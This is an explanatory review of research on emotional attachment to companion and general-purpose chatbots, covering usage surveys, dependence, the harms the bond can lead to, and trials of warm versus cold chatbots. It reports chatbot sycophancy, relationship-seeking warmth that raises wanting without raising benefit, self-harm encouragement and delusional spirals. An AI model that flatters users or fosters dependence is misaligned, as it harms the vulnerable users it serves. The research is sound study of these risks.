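# Harms that follow from emotional bonds with chatbots: lost human contact, encouragement of self-harm, and exploitation

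## What are emotional bonds with chatbots, and what makes a harm instrumental?

An emotional bond with a chatbot is a lasting attachment to a conversational computer program. The person confides in the chatbot, misses it when it is unavailable and treats it like a person. The bond may resemble a friendship, a romance or a relationship with a counsellor. Psychologists, regulators and courts are interested in these bonds mainly because they may lead people to spend less time with others, follow bad advice without questioning it, or give away money or secrets.

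Companion chatbots are one of two kinds of product that attract such bonds. They are conversational AIs that a company sells, or a user sets up, to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best known. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five such apps, cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, and notes how much users can customise the characters. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), though that total doesn't show how many users are emotionally attached to a chatbot.

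A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot built for many tasks. Some people treat one as a companion, and they seem to outnumber the users of dedicated companion apps. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes. Asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a companion app. On average, they spent about five and a half hours a week with it and had used it for about 19 months, though both figures varied very widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people who were using ordinary assistants for work drifted into relationships with them without having sought company.

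### How a program comes to seem like someone

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. By itself, the model can continue a love letter as readily as a tax form, so it has no settled character until developers add one.

Emotional bonds with chatbots begin with a persona. The developer writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which give it a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. The developer often also trains the model on sample conversations in the same voice. Companion apps let users create part of the persona themselves. The next element is memory. The model keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so the surrounding software stores earlier messages, or notes on them, and adds them to the text that the model receives. The chatbot can then ask how Tuesday's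 interview went, and the user feels remembered.

In training on approval, people rate or compare the model's replies, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that this approval comes from brief, isolated exchanges, while the finished product may talk to the same person for months. Training therefore builds in warmth that pleases raters in a short exchange, whether or not it benefits users over the long term.

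Relationship-seeking behaviour is chatbot conduct that invites a bond. Kirk and colleagues count humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user as examples. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another AI model score the replies for this behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year.

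Another result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what the user says or wants, whether or not that is warranted. In a May 2026 poll for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), more than a third of Americans who use AI in companionable ways said their bot agrees with them too much.

Chatbots are also available at any hour, never get bored and never need a favour in return. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) warn that the absence of any limit on use can easily foster dependence. People also readily attribute intentions and feelings to anything that behaves socially, which psychologists call anthropomorphism, and even very simple behaviour can prompt it. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA only picked out key words and turned them into open-ended questions, yet some people used it for emotional support.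 Weizenbaum opposed treating patients that way.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Most surveys count uses of chatbots, and a person can use a chatbot without forming an emotional bond with it. For example, a teenager who once asked ChatGPT whether a friend was angry with her has used it for personal advice, even if she never does so again. The figures below are therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of bonds than as a count of them.

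Before starting a trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults selected to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a higher figure for dedicated platforms, with 20.2% of its respondents having tried one. But that question covered lifetime use, and almost a third of those who said yes had used a platform only once or twice. About 9% of the whole sample used one at least weekly.

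Estimates of how many American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or companionship range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, and differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported the much higher figure and found that half of teenagers used companions regularly. That survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", a category that included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025).

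A later survey by the same organisation, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), questioned 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. That quarter is roughly 8% of all the children surveyed, which is probably closer to a count of bonds than any of the usage figures. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) offers evidence pointing the other way. When a separate national sample of the same ages had to name the one platform they could not live without, only 4% chose ChatGPT.

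The widest survey so far is Gallup's, from November 2026, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, the most common rating for an AI companionship was "medium". Among respondents with AI friends, almost half of Australians called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of Poles.

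Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. Among those under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a looser category, "significant emotional or social interactions", and puts the share at 27% of adults who use the internet. A third of that group, or about 9% of adults online, consider the AI a friend.

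Emotional and personal conversations are a small part of chatbot use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which discussion of relationships or personal reflection makes up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional. The share of people who have such conversations is much higher, which is possible because someone can send a hundred messages about spreadsheets and two about a divorce.

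### Harm that the bond leads to

Instrumental harm is harm that a bond leads to, as opposed to anything bad about the bond itself. Suppose a retired man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. He knows it is a program. He is content, sees his daughter and friends as often as he did before, takes medical questions to his doctor, pays a fee he can easily afford, and would manage well if the service closed. In this case, the bond has done him no instrumental harm.

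A critic may still think something is wrong. In such a relationship, as Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe it, the user discloses and the system responds without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability. The critic can also call the chatbot deceptive, because "I missed you" reports a feeling that, on the usual view, the program doesn't have. One could reply that the man knows this, so nobody has fooled him. Maurich Novelli and colleagues also describe a pragmatic position, alongside the sceptical one, that judges simulated empathy by how the recipient feels and whether it meets the recipient's needs. The man is doing well by that standard.

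The critic can still argue that someone may know a program feels nothing and yet regularly respond to it as though it did. People also seem to care who is behind the words. *Tool or Companion?* summarises an experiment by Wenger and colleagues in which participants often rated AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, yet generally chose to receive empathy from a human. If many people value being understood by someone, a bond with no one on the other side lacks something they value, however pleasant it is. Whether the retired man is therefore making a mistake depends on what makes a life go well, which surveys and experiments cannot settle.

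Claims of instrumental harm are different because evidence can count for or against them. They are also harder to check than the example suggests, since it stipulates that the man loses nothing. A real user might miss out on a friendship because the chatbot filled his evenings, and neither he nor a researcher would see that loss without some comparison. One person may also get real comfort from a chatbot while losing company through it, which makes the overall effect harder to judge. Experiments and reviews report better mood and less loneliness among users of companion chatbots, and some Replika users credit the app with easing suicidal thoughts.

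Bonds can do harm by three main routes:

- **Losing people.** Social displacement is the replacement of time or effort spent on people by time or effort spent on a chatbot. It can happen without any decision to withdraw, for instance when someone takes to the chatbot a worry that would once have prompted a phone call.
- **Trusting bad advice.** A user who feels understood may give a chatbot's words more weight than they deserve. The gravest form is self-harm encouragement: output that endorses, eases or fails to oppose a user's move towards self-injury or suicide. A slower one is the delusional spiral, a run of exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until it governs what the user does.
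- **Being exploited.** Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's attachment to get money, data, attention, sex or obedience. A company can do this through the design of its own product. Criminals can do it with a chatbot as their instrument, including for grooming, which is building trust with a person, usually a child, in order to abuse them sexually.

Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings and being distressed without it. It contributes to all of these harms. The distress is itself a harm, and it also makes the user less able to stop using the chatbot when the advice turns bad or the price goes up.

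Some harms from chatbots can occur without an emotional bond. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. Of these, 15 concern people who hand over their thinking to a chatbot and get worse at thinking, which can happen to a student who feels nothing for the program. Another 36 deal with dependence and attachment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

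In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different conditions by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, in loneliness, age and everything else, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the condition caused it. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot itself. They built five versions of one model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and 2,028 people each talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

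Such trials have important limits here. They last weeks, while the attachments that worry clinicians may take months or years to form. They also assign people a chatbot they did not choose. Most importantly, they are too small to detect rare, severe harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. At that rate, a trial of 2,028 people would include about three such users, spread over five versions of the model. It would also be unethical to assign a suicidal person to a chatbot to see whether it made matters worse.

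Surveys reach far more people, in their own lives and with chatbots they chose themselves, but a survey taken once can show only that two things are correlated. Among the children whom Common Sense Media questioned in March 2026, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely children may be more likely to use chatbots. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes the same problem in a survey of 5,500 pupils by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Pupils who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts, but Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, said that the data could not show which came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist outside the project, thinks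 from preliminary data that each may influence the other.

A long-term survey partly addresses this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. If heavy chatbot use in spring predicts more loneliness in autumn, even among people who were equally lonely to begin with, then lonely people seeking out chatbots can't fully explain the link. A third factor still could, such as a divorce between the two rounds that increases both loneliness and chatbot use.

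In safety tests often called vignette studies, researchers write messages from a fictional person, such as a teenager in crisis, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies against what a clinician would accept. This is the only safe way to find out how a chatbot responds in the most dangerous conversations, and researchers can repeat it on every new model. Diel and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that, by clinical standards, chatbots respond inappropriately to mental health queries. But vignette studies involve no real users, so they don't show how often people receive such replies, what they do next or whether they are harmed. Results also go out of date as companies change their models.

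Reports of single cases come from clinicians, journalists and, increasingly, lawsuits over users' deaths. When the chat record survives, it can show in detail what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered and in what order, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. So many people use these products that some will come to harm after a conversation that did not contribute to it. A court filing is also only one party's account until a court has tested it. Diel and colleagues therefore treat case reports and undecided lawsuits as neither representative of users in general nor proof of cause, though they note that clinicians and regulators started paying attention because such reports kept appearing.

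## How does attachment to a chatbot form, and when does it become dependence?

Many bonds with chatbots begin by accident. For example, someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with friendship at work, where two people first cooperate on a task and later confide in each other.

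A good experience of this kind can change where people want to go for support. In a study by Shi and colleagues, conducted with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to impersonal topics, who spent as long with the same chatbot, so familiarity alone can't explain the shift. These are stated preferences, however, and participants may have gone on confiding in their friends as before.

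Repeated contact can then deepen the bond. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how people respond to chatbots, summarises research by Skjuve and colleagues, who followed Replika users and found that trust and self-disclosure grew over time. It also reports Xie and Pentina's finding that distressed and isolated people could become attached to a chatbot that gave them emotional support and a sense of security.

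In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to observe attachment as it formed. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI, then invited some of them to chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot called Study Bot. It was instructed to act as an AI companion and listen, but had no life story or human-like face. On a seven-point scale, participants' attachment to Study Bot was lower than their attachment to their own companion by 0.3 points in the first week, 0.8 in the second and 0.2 in the fourth. They seem to have brought their old habits to the new chatbot, lost some enthusiasm, and then grown more attached to it again.

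Withdrawal, the restlessness participants expected to feel if they lost access, was about 0.65 points lower for Study Bot than for their own companions in the first week, and the gap was the same in the fourth. Four chats were enough to make a new chatbot feel like familiar company without making people expect to suffer if they lost it. All the participants already had companions, so the study can't show how quickly a newcomer would bond with a chatbot. Participation also fell from 110 people to 84, and those who disliked Study Bot may have been more likely to leave.

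### Attachment without dependence

An attachment can be strong without being harmful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) applies attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain how infants bond with their carers. The theory has four markers of attachment: people try to stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated, turn to that party for comfort, and draw enough confidence from the relationship to get on with their lives.

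De Freitas finds evidence of all four among users of companion chatbots. In one study, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. When Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder, and some users longed for their old companion.

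De Freitas acknowledges that the fourth marker has the least evidence, though it would best distinguish a bond that helps someone live independently from one that holds them back. Grief doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also grieve for friends they never depended on.

Emotional dependence goes further, because the person needs the chatbot to manage their feelings. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, applies it to anyone who seeks comfort or emotional support from the AI, and dependence in this sense was common. Stronger signs were much rarer. Users treated the AI as uniquely able to meet their needs in five of the 72 transcripts and expressed distress about the bond itself in two, though they did so repeatedly in at least one of those two.

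*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real-world chats with AI, describes severe cases of attachment in which users gave the AI a name and the role of romantic partner, repeatedly declared their love, and became distressed about limits on conversation length. Most attachment was to the AI itself rather than to a character the user had invented. The most common role users gave it was substitute therapist.

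### Liking and wanting

Liking something means enjoying it when you have it, while wanting it means feeling drawn to seek it out. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence, much of it from animals. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste, so researchers can look for signs of pleasure even when a rat makes no effort to get food. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food or drink, but they still licked their lips when a sweet solution was put in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without making them enjoy it more.

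Something similar happens in people. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug and another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to reminders of the drug, so they want it more even if they like it the same amount or less. Many people never reach this point. Among those who try heroin, 25–40% become addicted.

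Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a warning sign. People normally lose interest in things they stop enjoying, as when they drop a hobby that has started to bore them. Someone who keeps wanting the thing anyway may go on spending time and money on it for little in return.

But the gap doesn't prove dependence. Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, note that excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens, yet the couple still benefit from being together. So in their trial of relationship-seeking AI, they measured how much participants liked the chatbot, how much they wanted it, and whether they got anything lasting from it.

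### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

For the trial, Kirk and colleagues needed a chatbot whose warmth they could set precisely. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them in a series of layers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add at one of those layers. They trained it on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, subtracting it makes the model colder, and a multiplier sets the strength.

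They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. They chose this method over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to stop following instructions. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

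The researchers also randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a final survey about a month later.

After every session, participants rated how engaging they found the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings gradually fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones at about the same rate. Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful.

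Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which Kirk and colleagues use as a measure of separation distress. Agreement averaged 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by almost two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot permanently, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending.

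This measure also fits the theory imperfectly, because Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting a drug from distress at going without it, and point out that people relapse long after the distress has passed. A second measure is closer to what they mean by wanting. Participants who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

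The benefits participants got from the relationship did not grow to match. They felt 10.34 points better understood by the warm versions on average, but their sense of being understood declined by 1.70 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower for the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the discomfort that nearly human robots can cause.

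The median commercial model released in 2025 matched a steering setting of 0.28, and models were moving towards the peak as their relationship-seeking behaviour increased each year. In the researchers' tests, one unit of steering raised the relationship-seeking score by about 2.4 points. If scores kept rising by almost one point a year, the median model would reach +0.5 in roughly seven months. This estimate is loose because different AI graders scored the two sets of replies and the data end in 2025.

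Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. One reason may be that the warm versions seemed more personal even to people whose chatbot had no memory.

Because people's ratings of their own feelings can mislead, the researchers also tested behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% of participants chose to do it.

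Some of them were probably just being polite, as people often are to machines. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of around 28% in the single-conversation group. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this difference could partly reflect the kind of person who signs up for a month of daily chats. The warm versions also did not draw clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because the coldest version drew many too.

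Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. Over the month, warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with cold ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so any average benefit or harm would be very small. Warm versions improved people's mood straight after a chat by about 2.5 points, but that benefit shrank over time too.

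People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations failed to bring a benefit rather than doing direct harm, because people who had them did no worse than people who had only one conversation, while the policy debaters did better. This interpretation again depends on comparing two studies whose participants the researchers did not assign at random.

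All these results come from short chats with paid participants from an online panel, and Llama-3.1-70B is old and modest by current standards. Someone who talks to a companion for hours every night might bond far more strongly, or get more from the relationship.

### One extra case among 23 people

Averages can hide individuals who respond unusually, so Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant. One followed liking, based on how likeable and engaging the person found the chatbot, and the other followed wanting, based on sadness at the week's end. Participants fell into four groups:

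| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. This is a pattern of behaviour, not a diagnosis. A woman whose sadness rose from 10 to 15 out of 100 while her enjoyment fell slightly would fit the pattern, even if her life was going well.

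The size of the group is also unremarkable. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that warmth matters.

The researchers express that difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more of them to show the pattern. If 21% of people with a cold chatbot show it, their odds are 21 to 79, or 0.266. The trial found an odds ratio of 1.28 for warm versions, which raises the odds to 0.340 and the share to 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%. The increase is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23. Among 23 people with a warm chatbot, roughly five would have shown the pattern anyway, and one more would show it because of the warmth.

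The evidence for this effect is moderate. If warmth made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in 40.

Talking about emotional topics instead of policy had almost the same effect, with one extra case per 23 people. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations had an odds ratio of 1.70 compared with people who had neither. The number needed to harm fell to 11, which corresponds to a rise from about 18% to about 27%. This is roughly the sum of the two separate effects, so it can be explained without assuming that warmth and emotional talk amplify each other.

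Kirk and colleagues think the combined figure is closer to real life, since people usually bring personal matters to a companion. But the comparison group debated policy with an emotionally distant chatbot, which few people would do without a companion chatbot. They might ring a friend, watch television or use an ordinary assistant instead, and the trial can't show how a companion compares with those alternatives.

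### Telling dependence from heavy use

Most questionnaires on chatbot dependence draw on addiction research. Hwang and colleagues adapted theirs from a scale for Facebook. It covers withdrawal, salience (the chatbot dominates a person's thoughts) and tolerance (the person needs more and more of it for the same effect). *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale that focuses on feelings, such as sadness and anxiety at the thought of losing the connection.

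Other researchers measure problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. They ask about lost sleep, neglected tasks and hiding use from family. Problematic use and emotional dependence overlap, but either can occur without the other. A widower may feel lost without his evening chat and still sleep well and see his friends. A programmer may neglect other parts of life for a chatbot without feeling any affection for it.

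Time spent with a chatbot is a poor guide to attachment or dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' own accounts of dependence did not match existing measures well, especially those based on time. On average, participants disagreed with the statements meant to detect dependence.

Some psychologists argue that heavy ChatGPT use is a disorder only if the person has lost control of it and is suffering because of it. That threshold seems sensible for chatbot companions too. A nightly conversation is a habit that becomes dependence when the user can no longer settle their feelings without it.

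### Signs of trouble over a year

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with 114 adults from a five-week experiment in summer 2024. Some had used AI as they normally would. Others had agreed to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The second group grew more attached over the five weeks, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. A year later, the groups did not differ reliably in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. Five weeks of emotional conversation apparently didn't lead to later problems for most people, though a study this small could miss a modest effect.

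Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had used AI at all for escape or for company in 2024 scored about half a point higher a year later than those who had not. Practical motives and entertainment also predicted higher scores, and the study was too small to show that any one motive mattered more than the others.

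What people used AI for mattered more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and later problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency. Emotional use accounted for most of the link even among people with practical motives. This fits Shi and colleagues' description of people who start using AI for help with a task and continue using it for comfort.

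It is less certain that these were early signals. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had a problem in 2024, and their strong motives may have been a symptom of it. The researchers also asked about emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Both sets of questions asked about using AI to handle difficult feelings, but the link remained when the researchers removed the overlapping item.

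Suh and colleagues found that loneliness and mental health conditions at the start did not predict problematic use. Age was the only personal characteristic they tested that did, with older people scoring higher. This is only weak evidence that vulnerable users are not at greater risk, because the people who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition. In a separate four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which *The User-In-Context Framework* also summarises, people who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it at the start became more dependent.

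Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues rated themselves as increasingly dependent on AI over the whole period, while both their favourable and unfavourable opinions of it weakened. This looks a little like wanting without liking, but an opinion of AI in general is not the same as enjoyment of a particular chatbot. Dependence also stayed low, at about 7 on a scale from 5 to 20. Many users also stop using chatbots. Of 439 Character.AI users who answered a follow-up survey about a year later for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 108 no longer used chatbots at all.

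## Do people who bond with chatbots spend less time with other people?

According to the social displacement hypothesis, someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening takes much of that hour from time with other people, and ends up worse off. Researchers have made the same argument about earlier technologies. Robert Kraut, who co-wrote *Living with AI Companions*, asked in 1998 whether the internet was reducing people's social involvement.

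Time with a chatbot could, however, replace television, video games or sleep rather than time with people. It displaces human contact only if users see less of other people than they would have without the chatbot.

People who get good support from a chatbot may also be less inclined to turn to a friend the next time, a pattern that Shi and colleagues call path dependence.

A rival hypothesis is that chatbots make up for human contact that people already lacked. Long before ChatGPT existed, Americans were talking to each other less. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people, who carried devices that captured short stretches of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total drop of 28%. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed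 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used the chatbots did not directly predict loneliness, but the size of their social network and a tendency towards anxiety and low mood did.

The other competing view is that chatbots help people practise for human contact. The same Association for Psychological Science article describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation.

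All three accounts can be true of different people. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, one woman stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her nights texting her companion until she fell asleep. Another participant's friends lived in other cities and were usually busy, so the companion may have taken little time away from them.

The hypotheses imply different average changes in human contact. If chatbots displace people, contact should fall when someone starts using a chatbot and recover when they stop. If chatbots only fill a gap, contact should already be low beforehand and stay about the same. If they provide practice, contact should rise.

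### Adding a chatbot to people's days

Most trials have given people a chatbot and looked for changes in their social lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the four-week ChatGPT trial in which Shi and colleagues measured preferences for human or AI support. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

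An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, drew different conclusions. Fang and colleagues reported that voice chatbots seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, at least at low levels of use, and that personal conversations left them slightly lonelier. Those estimates adjusted for how long each participant chatted. This is risky because the assigned condition itself affected chatting time. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, while people with text averaged 4.35. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

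The link between heavier use and worse outcomes has a related weakness. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot but let them choose how long to use it, so this part of the trial shows only a correlation. For example, someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and then chatted for longer in the third.

Shi and colleagues found that personal conversations with a chatbot made participants less inclined to take their problems to a human. Yet people assigned to personal topics did not socialise significantly less than those assigned to impersonal ones. A change in preference may take longer than a month to affect behaviour, or people may express the preference without acting on it.

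Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot at all changes how much people socialise. Participants socialised slightly less by the end, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friendships, family and belonging. The groups also did not differ in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

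The trial had about 78 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Kirk and colleagues ran a trial large enough to detect much smaller effects and also found no discernible benefit to social health, though all their participants had a chatbot.

Because the comparison group played word games, the trial also could not detect the simplest kind of displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. Ten minutes of Wordle take up as much of the day as ten minutes of Replika, so if both groups had given up ten minutes with their families, the trial would have shown no difference between them.

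One difference was that Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game players after one week and again after two (about 1.95 compared with about 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21, the gap was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a desire to connect with other people, which would fit the practice hypothesis. But the questions asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", without specifying a human. People whose chatbot had left them feeling short of company might have given the same answers.

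Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. But they did not tend to score higher for social health, so they may have formed a favourable impression without much changing in their lives.

There is somewhat better evidence that regular emotional conversation with AI doesn't put people off human company within a few weeks. Guingrich and Graziano summarise the five-week experiment whose participants Suh and colleagues later followed up. People who had social and emotional conversations with AI every day said they liked spending time with others, and this preference grew over the experiment.

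These trials also involved little chatbot use. The social users of AI in *Self-Expansion Through AI* averaged about 47 minutes a day, almost nine times as long as the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. A chatbot that most people stop using can't take much time from their friends, and the people at greatest risk are presumably those who would have kept using it.

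### Taking AI away

A trial by Zhao and colleagues tests more directly whether chatbots displace human contact. ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group interacted more with other people, and their loneliness fell further. If the longer break had no effect on loneliness, a gap in loneliness at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 36.

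The displacement hypothesis predicts that people will have more contact with others when their chatbots are taken away. If chatbots only filled time people would otherwise have spent alone, taking them away should have left people with the same amount of human company and perhaps feeling lonelier.

But the trial covered every use of AI, and an emotional bond is only one possible reason for the result. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, and the two may end up having lunch together. That would be displacement, since ChatGPT had been replacing human contact, but the harm would not have come from attachment.

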